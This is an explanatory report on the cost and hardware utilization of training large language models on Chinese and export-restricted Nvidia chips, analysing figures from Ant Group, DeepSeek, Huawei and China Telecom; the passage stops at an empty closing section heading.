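# Training large AI models on Chinese and lower-end chips: reported cost and utilization

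## How is training efficiency measured, and why do the figures mislead?

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through it in batches, adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to improve its predictions of the next token. Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication, and developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic. Two common measures of a run's efficiency are the share of its chips' maximum speed that it reached and the cost of training on a trillion tokens. Chinese companies have published both figures for runs on chips slower than the best ones from Nvidia, the leading US maker.

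Chinese developers use lower-end chips largely because they cannot get enough of the better ones. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, describes persistent shortages of fast chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H800, while weaker ones were easier to find. The Chinese developer DeepSeek designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), it installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

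Discussions of these runs often mix up two groups of chips. The first is lower-end Nvidia chips, which Nvidia cut down so that it could sell them in China. They include the H800, which shares the H100's design but has slower links between chips in a server (400 gigabytes per second instead of 900), and the H20, which lost most of its arithmetic speed. The second is domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, which are designed in China and need their own software. A good result on H800s is evidence that developers can work around weakened Nvidia hardware, but only results on domestic chips bear on whether China can do without Nvidia.

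### The computation in a training run

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. For training, they use a rule of thumb:

Training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from two passes through the model. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, adds 4 because it needs two matrix products of the same size for every one in the forward pass. One gives the change for the layer's own parameters, and the other gives the error signal that the previous layer needs to calculate its own change. The chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* derives this count matrix by matrix. *Scaling Laws for Neural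 Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the same count, and in October 2026 *Truncate or Not?* still called the split into 2 and 4 "the usual convention".

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. An MoE model has many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 500 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, needs about as much computation per token as a dense model with 20 billion. The appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, already had a column for the fraction of parameters active per token.

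### From tokens per second to a percentage and a price

Every chip has a peak throughput, the most operations per second it can do on paper. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) compares a run's useful work with that peak:

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput per chip)

Suppose a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second (300 TFLOP/s), trains a model with 20 billion active parameters at a million tokens per second. Each token needs 6 × 20 billion = 120 billion operations, so the model needs 120,000 trillion operations per second. The cluster's peak is 300,000 trillion, so the MFU is 40% and each chip delivers 120 TFLOP/s of useful work.

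The cost follows from the same quantities. Dividing the computation for a trillion tokens by what one chip delivers gives chip-seconds, and dividing by 3,600 turns these into chip-hours:

Cost per trillion tokens = hourly price per chip × (6 × active parameters × 10¹²) ÷ (3,600 × peak throughput × MFU)

In the example, a trillion tokens take about 278,000 chip-hours. At an invented price of $2 per hour, that is about $556,000.

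When two chips train the same model, their relative cost depends only on each chip's hourly price divided by its delivered throughput. If both run at 40% MFU, a chip with half the hourly price but only 40% of the peak speed is 25% more expensive per token. It would need 50% MFU to break even. A claim that weaker chips are cheaper therefore depends partly on MFU, even if the developer doesn't state it. Ant Group published hourly prices, peak speeds and a cost per trillion tokens, which this formula relates. The formula covers one successful pass over the data, so failed runs and smaller experiments add to the cost.

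### One run, several percentages

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) depends heavily on choices about how to calculate it, so two engineers can report very different percentages for the same run without either making a mistake.

Attention is the largest source of ambiguity in the numerator. In this step, a model relates each token to others in the text. Part of the calculation multiplies tokens by each other instead of by parameters, so the rule of 6 doesn't count it. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows the formula from Google's paper on its PaLM model, which adds 12 × layers × model width × sequence length to the operations per token. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open coding model, halves the 12 to 6 because a language model relates each token only to earlier ones, so half of the token pairs never need computing. Some developers omit the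 term.

DeepSeek's engineers published the first two versions of MFU for a V3 training run that processed 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 H800s. The MFU is 43.7% if attention is counted in full, and 38.9% if only the causal half is counted (each token and the ones before it). They divided by the chip's peak speed in BF16, a 16-bit number format, although V3 did much of its arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip is about twice as fast. The table adds the values that other choices would give. The row without attention uses the rule of 6 with V3's 37 billion active parameters, as listed in Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025).

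| Attention operations | MFU against BF16 peak | MFU against FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Counted in full | 43.7% | about 21.9% |
| Causal half only | 38.9% | about 19.5% |
| Left out | about 34.6% | about 17.3% |

The training speed is identical in all six cells. Since V3 mixed the two formats, neither peak is quite right for it. Putting the 43.7% into the cost formula above, which leaves attention out, gives a cost about 21% too low. That error is as large as the whole saving Ant Group reported.

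Attention takes a larger share of the computation as texts get longer. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio of full attention to all other computation, for a typical design, as the sequence length divided by eight times the model's width. For a width of 8,192, that is about 6% at 4,096 tokens and 100% at 65,536. Works from 2026 still count attention differently. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, counts it in full for runs on Nvidia chips. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Huawei and Zhejiang University, counts only the causal half. The US developer Reflection leaves attention out in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and estimates that this omits about 2% of the operations in pre-training, the long first phase. Reflection's MFU falls from 21% in that phase to 7.7% in a later one with texts of up to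 512,000 tokens. Some of that drop may come from leaving attention out, because attention usually takes up more of the computation at such lengths.

Recomputation is easier to account for, because by convention MFU excludes it. Training has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. A developer short of memory can discard them and calculate them again, which adds up to one extra forward pass and raises the operations per parameter and token from 6 to as many as 8. Hardware FLOPs utilization includes the repeated operations, so a chip that is busy at 40% of its peak under full recomputation has an MFU of only 30%. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines both measures and reports that full recomputation adds 30–40% to training time. With the paper's own method, which repeats only the steps that need little compute,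 the two measures nearly agree, with an MFU of 56.3% and a hardware utilization of 57.0% for a model with a trillion parameters. Reporting hardware utilization as MFU therefore overstates the efficiency of a run that uses recomputation to save memory.

Utilization figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C can also mislead because each card holds two dies, which software treats as separate devices. Sun and colleagues trained a 505-billion-parameter MoE model on 384 cards, or 768 dies, and measured 67.4 TFLOP/s per die. Dividing that by their per-die peak of about 353 TFLOP/s gives an MFU of 19.1%. Dividing the per-die speed by the per-card peak would give under 10%, and dividing the per-card speed by the per-die peak would give 38%. They inferred the 353 TFLOP/s peak from the ratio of speed to MFU in their training logs rather than taking it from a data sheet.

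MFU also depends on when it is measured. The 19.1% is an average over 21 training steps, which took less than three minutes. Ding and colleagues ask contributors to measure at least five steps after five warm-up steps. Such steady-state values are useful for comparing software, but they leave out the time that real runs lose to crashes. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia chips for 21.9 days and had to recover the run 103 times. After a restart, speed typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal. The run's MFU was 21% in steady state and 18% averaged over all executed steps. Only 77% of the total time went into steps that the final model kept; the rest included 1.7 days in which the cluster did other work. Dividing the computation for Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens by what the chips could have done over the full 21.9 days gives about 13%, so a budget based on the 21% would be roughly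 40% too low.

### Why the chip and the model both matter

Even with identical accounting, a chip can have a higher MFU than another and still do less work per second. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, so its arithmetic units sit idle if memory is too slow. Suppose a fast chip has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s, a slow one has a peak of 150, and both fetch 3 terabytes per second. To stay busy, the fast chip needs about 333 operations for every byte it fetches, and the slow one needs 50. On a task with 100 operations per byte, the fast chip reaches 300 TFLOP/s, or 30% of its peak, while the slow one can reach 100% of its peak, which is only 150 TFLOP/s.

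The same reasoning applies to the links between chips. Of Nvidia's two cut-down chips, the H20 makes a high MFU easier to reach because its arithmetic speed was reduced, while the H800 makes it harder because its links were slowed. DeepSeek's engineers had to set aside up to 20 of each H800's processing units to handle communication. Ascend chips also lack the H20's advantage. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes them as having much computing power relative to their memory and network bandwidth. Huawei's engineers chose a wider model partly for that reason. As matrices grow, the arithmetic grows faster than the data to be moved, so wide models keep such chips busier.

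MoE models make high utilization harder to reach. They split a layer's work among many small experts, so each matrix product is smaller and does fewer operations per byte of data moved. All the experts take up memory, even though each token uses only a few. The chips also have to send tokens to the chips that hold their experts and bring the results back, twice per layer. When one expert receives too many tokens, the chips holding the others have to wait for it. DeepSeek limited the traffic by sending each token to experts on at most four servers.

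Sun and colleagues reached 48% MFU with a dense model of about 7 billion parameters, compared with 19.1% for their large MoE model on the same type of chip. The two runs are hard to compare because the MoE run used six times as many dies and recomputed most of its layers, while the dense run recomputed nothing. Their breakdown of the MoE run is more informative. Communication that the system could not overlap with arithmetic took 31.4% of the time, and the largest part of this was sending tokens to experts. But arithmetic took 65.1%, so removing all communication delays and idle time would have raised the MFU to only about 29%. Most of the shortfall from peak therefore arose while the chips were computing, in part because they repeated work that MFU does not count.

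Training can be cheaper even at a lower MFU. An MoE model with 20 billion active parameters at 25% MFU processes 2.5 times as many tokens per chip as a dense model with 100 billion parameters at 50%. Neither percentage measures how good the resulting model is per token or per dollar.

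## Where does Ant Group's 20% saving come from?

In March 2025, Ant Group reported in *Every FLOP Counts* that cheaper chips had cut the computing cost of training a large language model by about 20%. Ant pre-trained the model, Ling-Plus, on about 9 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. Ant estimated that training on a trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on a fast chip it called Device D and 5.08 million on a "lower-specification hardware system". The saving over 9 trillion tokens would be about 11.4 million yuan, or $1.6 million at the exchange rate of the time.

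Ant did not disclose which devices made up the cheaper system, or in what proportions, but it published hourly prices and peak speeds for five devices. These figures can be used with the cost formula to calculate how efficiently each device would have to run to produce the saving.

### From prices to utilization

Training Ling-Plus on a trillion tokens takes about 1.73 × 10²³ operations by the rule of 6. At 27.5 yuan per hour, 6.35 million yuan buys about 231,000 hours on Device D. Finishing the training in that time requires about 208 TFLOP/s per chip, or 21% of its peak.

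The first three columns of figures below come from Ant. The last two are calculated from them, and the final column shows the MFU each device would need to train on a trillion tokens for 5.08 million yuan if used alone.

| Device | Peak TFLOP/s | Memory | Yuan per hour | Yuan per hour for 100 TFLOP/s of peak | MFU needed for 5.08 million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7.00 | 1.89 | 17.9% |
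| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.50 | 3.75 | 35.4% |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10.00 | 3.21 | 30.3% |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.50 | 2.78 | 26.3% |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 | 3.84 | 36.3% |

These percentages leave out attention. Counting it would raise all of them by the same factor and would not change the comparison.

Only A costs less than D per unit of peak throughput. If every device ran at 21% MFU, training on a trillion tokens would cost about 4.3 million yuan on A, 32% less than on D. On B, C and E, it would cost 15% to 38% more than on D. Ant could therefore have saved 20% by using A even if it ran less efficiently than D, but to save as much with B, C or E, it would have had to run them far more efficiently than D.

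That is possible for chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory, so 36% on E is plausible. A mix of devices could also produce the 5.08 million yuan cost, for example if Ant trained on half the tokens with A at 21% MFU and on the other half with C at 26%. The published figures don't include the device mix, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the saving came from cheap chips and how much from good software.

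### Which chips were they?

Ant identified the devices only by letter, so any names are inferences from their specifications. Device D looks like an Nvidia H100 or H800, which have the same peak speed and memory size. E looks like an H20, and C like Nvidia's older A100. A resembles Huawei's Ascend 910B. B has no clear match, and though it could be a chip from Ant's affiliate Alibaba, that is a guess.

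Other details in *Every FLOP Counts* fit this reading. Ant ran the finished Ling-Plus in FP8 on eight E devices, and the H20 supports FP8, as do Nvidia's other Hopper chips. Ant's engineers also had to correct a "vendor version" of Megatron on A. Megatron is Nvidia's training framework, so a separate vendor version suggests that another company makes A. *Ling*, a guide from Ant's open-source AI group InclusionAI, has instructions for running Ling-Plus on Ascend servers, but this is weaker evidence because running a finished model is much easier than training one.

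Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-backed Ant touts AI breakthrough on Chinese chips* (Chen, 2025) cited unnamed people who said Ant had trained models on chips from Alibaba and Huawei. One of them said Ant still used Nvidia chips but relied mostly on Chinese chips and those of the US company AMD for its latest models. Ant declined to comment to Bloomberg. According to China Daily, Ant said it had used domestic chips, with computing costs about 20% lower, as well as Nvidia chips. Ant Group's *Ling*, a later overview of the model series, reports that the first generation showed training was feasible on "non-A100/H100" hardware and completed the adaptation to domestic platforms.

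Ant very probably used domestic chips, then, and A's low price makes it the simplest explanation for the saving. But Ant's paper attributes the 20% to lower-specification hardware, which could include Nvidia's H20. Many headlines credited Chinese chips with the whole saving, including TechNode's *Ant Group cuts AI costs by 20% using Chinese chips* (2025) and TechRepublic's *Ant Group Slashes AI Costs by 20% With Chinese-Made Chips* (2025). TechRepublic's summary also mentioned lower costs for inference (running a finished model), but Ant's 20% covers only the computing cost of pre-training.

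### What would erase the saving?

The two systems would cost the same if either D cost 22 yuan per hour instead of 27.5 or Ant ran D at 26.3% MFU instead of the assumed 21%.

An MFU of 21% is modest but not suspiciously low. Reflection reached the same figure in steady state on Nvidia chips in 2026. DeepSeek reached about 34.6% with V3, excluding attention. At that rate, a trillion tokens of Ling-Plus training on D would cost about 3.9 million yuan, 24% less than on Ant's cheaper system. Ant might not have matched that rate, because DeepSeek used FP8 arithmetic and software tailored to the H800. But a company with DeepSeek's software and Ant's prices might have found the fast chip cheaper.

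Ant's price for D may also reflect the shortage of such chips in China. If so, part of the saving comes from D being expensive rather than from the other devices being efficient. This matters less to a company that cannot buy enough of D at any reasonable price than the finding that it can train the model on other hardware at all.

The price per chip-hour also excludes the cost of having engineers move a model to unfamiliar chips. This cost is largely fixed, so it matters less on a longer run or when a company reuses the software for later models. It could be substantial compared with a saving of about $1.6 million on a single run.

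### Moving one model between chips

Ant trained on several clusters with different chips, networks and storage, so it needed software that hid these differences. DLRover, its open-source system for managing distributed training, provides a single interface to several training frameworks. XPUTimer, a profiler, records how long operations take on each accelerator, which helps engineers trace a slow or stalled job to a particular machine or piece of code.

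EDiT, a training method from Ant, reduces the time that chips spend waiting for one another. In ordinary synchronous training, all chips combine their results after every batch, so they have to wait for the slowest machine. EDiT builds on local SGD, in which each group of chips takes several steps on its own copy of the model before the groups average their copies. In the asynchronous variant, the groups synchronize after a fixed time rather than a fixed number of steps, so faster groups complete more steps. Ant reports a speed-up of up to 66.1%, but a gain that large is only possible where synchronous training wastes a lot of time, for instance because some machines are slow or the links between them are weak. EDiT would save less time on a uniform, well-connected cluster, so the figure doesn't show how much EDiT contributed to the 20% saving.

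Storage was another source of delay. Training jobs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, so that they can restart after a crash. Ant built a storage system called PCache that uses the solid-state drives already inside the training servers. With 512 accelerators, saving a checkpoint took 90 seconds on PCache and 240 seconds on GPFS, a widely used commercial file system. In a job with 5,000 accelerators, spreading the writing over more machines halved the delay. A second tool, Babel, copies data between clusters. It cut the time to list 190 million files from over six hours to about ten minutes.

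Ant's engineers also had to deal with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Faulty accelerators and particular combinations of data and training state can both cause them. Short spikes do little harm, but long ones can reduce benchmark scores to nearly random levels. When the system detects a spike, it skips that update and puts the data back into a later batch. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate, which makes each change to the parameters smaller.

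The hardest part was getting different chips to train the same model in the same way. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and chips and their software libraries differ in details like these. In an MoE model, a tiny difference can change which expert receives a token. Over many thousands of steps, these differences can build up until the training runs visibly diverge.

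Ant first checked that basic operations and communication matched across platforms, apart from small rounding errors. But the prediction error still developed differently after the move. Ant then compared the frameworks module by module and found problems unrelated to rounding. These were in how the software split matrices across chips, in communication operations, and in the error signals for the router, which assigns tokens to experts. Such errors could look negligible in individual tests. Ant considered a platform ready only after aligning both the forward and backward passes.

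### Was the resulting model as good?

Cheaper training is a saving only if the model is no worse. Ant compared Ling-Plus with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model, and DeepSeek-V2.5, an MoE model. It also listed separate scores for Ling-Plus on Devices A and D. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Ling-Plus (A) | Ling-Plus (D) | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
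| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 67.6 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 64.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 43.8 | 42.6 | 48.0 | 41.7 |
| MATH (without worked examples) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 33.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.8 | 25.9 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| BFCL-v2 (use of software tools) | 74.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 58.2 |

Ling-Plus was roughly on par with Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V2.5. It trailed Qwen2.5-72B on knowledge and science and beat DeepSeek-V2.5 on most of these tests, though not on programming. It needs about 40% as many operations per token as Qwen2.5-72B. Ant ran all the tests in its own evaluation framework and acknowledged that its base model was inferior to DeepSeek-V3, the strongest open model at the time.

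Comparisons with other companies' models are weak evidence about the chips, because the data and designs differ too. The scores on A and D are more direct evidence, and they are almost identical. The widest gap, on AIME, is two problems out of 30. But Ant describes the comparison only as one of performance "using different AI accelerators". This could mean two separately trained versions, which would be good evidence that A trains equally good models. It could also mean one set of parameters running on two kinds of chip, which would show only that A computes the answers correctly.

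### Ling-1T and the return to Hopper

The effect of software is easier to see in Ant's next generation of models. *Every Activation Boosted* (October 2025), a report by Ant's Ling team, covers Ling-1T, an MoE model with a trillion parameters, 51 billion of them active. Starting from a modified version of Megatron with FP8 arithmetic, the team raised the training MFU from 16.9% to 31.4% on the same 2,016 Hopper chips.

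| Cumulative changes | MFU | Gain in speed over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 baseline | 16.9% | |
| More even pipeline stages | 23.8% | 41% |
| DeepEP communication within servers | 27.1% | 14% |
| Fused kernels | 29.4% | 8% |
| Faster recomputation of experts | 31.4% | 7% |

The largest gain came from rebalancing the pipeline. Ling-1T is too large for a single chip, so the team divided its layers into 21 consecutive stages on different groups of chips, with each stage passing batches to the next. If one stage takes longer, the rest wait for it. Ling-1T's stages were uneven because a few of its layers are dense, and because an extra module that learns to predict tokens further ahead takes about 1.7 times as long as a normal MoE layer. The team changed the framework to allow different numbers of layers in each stage and to split the extra module between stages.

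DeepEP is a communication library from DeepSeek that sends tokens to their experts. Most of its benefit here came from combining operations rather than from sending less data. Fused kernels also merge several small operations into one, which reduces memory access and the host processor's work. The team also found that it could skip the last part of each expert's recomputation, since the backward pass does not use the result. With a router that assigned tokens at random, the MFU was 32.8%, so uneven demand for experts accounted for only a small part of the remaining loss of utilization.

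The 31.4% MFU is probably relative to the chip's BF16 peak. The team reports that FP8 raised MFU by about 15% over BF16, which would be hard to achieve if the switch also doubled the peak used to calculate MFU. If the BF16 peak was used and the chips had the peak speed of an H100 or H800, 2,016 of them would need about 113 days to process the 20 trillion tokens of Ling-1T's main pre-training phase. At the original 16.9%, they would need 210 days. The same number of H20s would take about two years even at 31.4%, so the Hopper chips were almost certainly not all H20s.

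These measurements weaken the case that fast chips were inherently more expensive for Ant. At 31.4% MFU, training Ling-Plus on a trillion tokens with Device D would cost about 4.3 million yuan, less than the 5.08 million on the cheaper system. Without the 15% gain from FP8, MFU would be about 27%, still slightly above the break-even point of 26.3%. Ling-1T is a different model, and similar software work might have sped up the other devices too. But seven months after its cost claim, Ant had shown that better software on one kind of chip could cut costs by far more than the 20% difference between systems.

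The report treats Hopper as the standard platform and training on other hardware as an occasional need. For Ling-flash-2.0, a smaller model in the series, the team compared runs on Hopper and non-Hopper chips and found that prediction error differed by less than 0.1% on average. Ant could therefore still switch chips, although the published training figures for its largest model came from Nvidia hardware.

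Some of Ant's 2026 models build on that training. Ant Group presented Ling-2.5-1T, released in February, as an evolution of the Ling 2.0 series. *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes upgrading the Ling 2.0 base model with further pre-training and post-training instead of starting from scratch. It is unclear which chips Ant used for this additional work.

Ant Group's overview also names no training chips for the newer generations, Ling 3.0 to 3.2, which Ant released between July and November 2026. In August, the team reported on its blog, Ant Ling, that it had run Ling-3.0-flash on four Nvidia B200s, which are a generation newer than Hopper, but that was a test of inference speed and does not identify the hardware used to train the model.

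## How much of their peak do Huawei's chips deliver in training?

In 2025, Huawei reported training a dense model on its Ascend chips at more than 52% MFU and a large MoE model at 30%. Both figures are close to what developers report for Nvidia chips. But Huawei's published speed for the MoE model works out to only about 57 TFLOP/s per chip, a sixth of what DeepSeek got from each H800. Later runs on the newer Ascend 910C delivered more. In every case, the team that trained the model also took the measurements.

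### Pangu Ultra: 52% with a dense model

Pangu Ultra, released in April 2025, has 135 billion parameters. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips, each with 64 GB of memory. The engineers split the model's layers into eight pipeline stages, with one server of eight chips per stage, and ran 128 copies in parallel.

The first problem was idle time in the pipeline. Later stages wait for the first sequences to reach them, and early stages finish before the batch ends. With 2,048 sequences per batch, each copy of the model gets 16, so with eight stages the idle share is 7 ÷ (7 + 16), or about 30%. Huawei's engineers gave each server six small groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large group. Sequences then reach the last server much sooner, which cuts the idle share to 7 ÷ (7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%. With the load balanced across stages, MFU was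 about 43%.

Further changes raised utilization from 43% to over 52%. The engineers split matrix products into pieces so that chips could send finished pieces while calculating the next ones. They also wrote a fused attention operation for Ascend. Training sequences often contain several unrelated documents, and a mask prevents tokens in one document from attending to another. The new operation derives this mask from a small template instead of building it in full for every sequence. Other changes merged small operations and divided long documents more evenly among chips. *Pangu Ultra* reports only the combined gain and calls it a 9% relative improvement, but a rise from 43% to 52% is nine percentage points, or about 21% in relative terms.

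How attention operations are counted has little effect on this result. At the 4,096-token length Huawei used for most of the training, counting them in full adds about 7% to the total operation count.

### Pangu Ultra MoE: from 18.9% to 30%

A month later, Huawei described an MoE model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. The first training setup processed 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips, at 18.9% MFU. The final one processed 1.46 million on about 6,000 chips, at 30.0% MFU. Speed per chip rose by about 60%, and the rest of the 2.4-fold increase in total speed came from using more chips.

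Huawei's engineers first chose the model's shape by using a simulator to estimate the speed of about 10,000 designs on the Ascend 910B. They picked one with 61 layers and a width of 7,680, which in simulation trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical design with 66 layers. They also made matrix dimensions multiples of 256, because the chip's matrix unit works on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers and leaves part of its capacity unused when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into those blocks. The simulator slightly underestimated training time, predicting 15.5 seconds for a training pass that took 17.2.

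The next problem was communication between experts. Huawei spread the experts in each layer over four servers, and the links between servers are much slower than those inside them. If each token is sent separately to its eight experts, up to eight copies cross the slow links. In Huawei's hierarchical scheme, each server sends every token once to each of the other three servers. Each receiving server then keeps the tokens its experts need and distributes them over its fast internal links. Some tokens cross the slow links unnecessarily, but the traffic on those links drops from up to eight copies per token to three.

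The engineers scheduled most of the remaining communication to run during computation. While a chip waits for data from the backward pass of one batch, it computes the forward pass of another. It can also postpone calculating the changes to the experts' parameters until it would otherwise be idle, because no other operation in the pass depends on them. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE*, 95% of communication in the MoE layers overlapped with other work. A pipeline layout like Pangu Ultra's also cut idle time from 19.0% to 10.5%.

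To save memory, the first setup recomputed whole layers during the backward pass. The final setup recomputes only results that take a lot of memory to store but little time to recompute, such as the keys and values used in attention. It moves some results that are slower to recompute to the host processor's memory during the forward pass, then fetches them shortly before the backward pass uses them.

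The table shows Huawei's cumulative gains. The MFU values between the first and last rows are calculated from them.

| Cumulative changes | Gain over baseline | MFU | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 18.9% | |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% | 15.8% |
| Overlap of communication and arithmetic | 28.6% | 24.3% | 11% |
| Host optimization | 49.2% | 28.2% | 16% |
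| Fused operations | 58.7% | 30.0% | 6% |

Optimizing the host processors helped as much as saving memory. These processors send instructions to the Ascend chips, which sit idle if the instructions arrive late. Huawei's engineers removed points where the host processors and Ascend chips had to wait for each other, and tied each process to particular processor cores.

Huawei's engineers also balanced the load across experts. A planner predicts demand for each expert from recent steps and moves experts between chips so that no chip gets far more tokens than the others. Huawei credits this with a 10% relative gain in MFU, but doesn't list it as a separate row in its breakdown. The engineers decided against the easier method of discarding tokens when an expert is full, because in Huawei's test on a 20-billion-parameter model it dropped about 6% of tokens and clearly increased prediction error.

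### Which peak does the 30% imply?

Based on Sun and colleagues' training logs, one die of the 910C has an implied peak of about 353 TFLOP/s. Training Pangu Ultra MoE takes about 234 billion operations per token, at 6 operations for each of its 39 billion active parameters. At the published speed of 1.46 million tokens per second on 6,000 chips, each chip delivers about 57 TFLOP/s, roughly half of the 106 TFLOP/s that would be 30% of that peak.

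If 57 TFLOP/s is 30% of the peak, the peak is only about 190 TFLOP/s. The first setup's speed and MFU imply almost the same peak, so Huawei seems to have calculated MFU the same way for both setups. Including the computation for attention raises the implied peak. With sequences of 8,192 tokens and attention dimensions like DeepSeek-V3's, the peak would be about 240 TFLOP/s counting only the causal half of attention, and 290 counting all of it. To reach 353 TFLOP/s, the calculation would have to count full attention on sequences of about 13,000 tokens.

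The Pangu Ultra MoE run probably used the 910B, the chip in Huawei's simulations. Ant's Device A, which resembles the 910B, has a listed peak of 370 TFLOP/s. At that peak, and without counting attention operations, the run's MFU would be about 15%, half the published figure. Huawei may have counted considerably more operations or used a slower version of the chip. The dense model's throughput is uncertain for the same reason, since its 52% MFU means 184 TFLOP/s if the chip's peak is 353 TFLOP/s, but 99 TFLOP/s if the peak is 190.

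### Later runs on the Ascend 910C

China Telecom has trained several generations of models on Ascend chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes software for models, the largest of which have more than a trillion parameters. The software includes a planner that uses mathematical optimization to divide a model among chips. The report's conclusion mentions "substantial gains in training throughput" but gives no number.

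*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from the same company, is more specific, although it reports relative gains instead of MFU. China Telecom pre-trained a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. It dropped pipeline stages, which eliminated the idle time they cause. Each chip instead stores a slice of every layer, and the chips assemble a full layer just before they need it. This requires a lot of communication, which is practical because Huawei's SuperPoD systems connect hundreds of chips with fast links. Only combined updates to the parameters cross the slower links between SuperPoDs.

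According to the abstract, this change gave a 16.1% gain. In a test on 1,024 chips, the time per step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds, a gain of about 14%. But a better pipeline schedule had already cut the time to 34.2 seconds, so removing the stages altogether added only about 8%.

Each step covered 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens, so these step times work out to about 132,000 tokens per second. By the rule of 6, that is roughly 13 TFLOP/s per chip, which is low. But the rule leaves out attention, which is a large part of the work at such lengths, so this estimate is a poor guide to the speed of ordinary pre-training on shorter texts.

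China Telecom reserved some host processor cores for training and moved background services to others. This raised speed by 1–2% on 512 cards and by 5–10% on 8,192. When more chips have to wait for one another, a delay in at least one of them is more likely. If each card had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a delay in any step, at least one would be late in 5% of steps with 512 cards and in 56% with 8,192. Tests on small clusters can therefore miss problems that matter in a full run.

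Sun and colleagues trained their 505-billion-parameter MoE model with HyperParallel-FSDP, the software that let China Telecom drop pipeline stages. The run processed 421,000 tokens per second on 384 cards, spending 2.9% of its time assembling layers from slices and 19.5% sending tokens to experts. The team had no other system to compare it with at this size. On their smaller dense model, HyperParallel-FSDP reached 48% MFU and a version of Megatron reached 35.7%, but the team ran each system only once.

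*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives the highest MFU for a very large MoE model on the 910C, at 34.22%. The institute's engineers adapted DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, to operations research problems such as scheduling and logistics. They started at 11.67% MFU with openly available software and improved on it by dividing the model differently across chips, coordinating chips and host processors better, and rewriting slow operations. This was post-training, but it consisted of further training on text and worked examples, so it used the same forward and backward passes as pre-training. It is still weaker evidence of long-term reliability than a pre-training run lasting months.

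Communication took 52% of the chips' working time before these changes. Most of that time went to combining results across chips and passing data between pipeline stages. Expert traffic made up only 14.5% of communication time, unlike in Sun and colleagues' run, so the bottleneck depends on how a team divides the model as well as on the hardware.

### Strong matrix units, weaker support

An Ascend chip has cube units that multiply matrices and vector units that handle operations on individual numbers, such as normalization and activation functions. China Telecom describes the 910C as strong in matrix arithmetic but more constrained in vector arithmetic and memory bandwidth. The chip's peak is based on the cube units, which may sit idle while the vector units work or data arrives from memory.

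Each layer adds normalization, routing and data movement. China Telecom therefore compared a 60-layer model with a 45-layer model that had wider experts and a similar number of total and active parameters. The 45-layer model trained about 10% faster, in line with Huawei's simulations for Pangu Ultra MoE.

Measurements in *SLAI T-Rex* show that memory limits the chip even in matrix multiplication. During ordinary matrix products, the chip was loading data 96% of the time but multiplying only 53% of the time. It made better use of its multipliers during the matrix products inside experts.

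Sparse attention was a worse fit for the chip. DeepSeek-V4 saves computation by letting each token attend to only a selection of earlier ones, but the chip has to find those tokens in scattered places in memory and collect them. This took about a quarter of the computing time, more than all the matrix products together, and left the arithmetic units mostly idle. A design that reduces the number of operations can therefore lower MFU on a chip that is best at large, regular matrix products.

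### Delivered throughput compared with Nvidia

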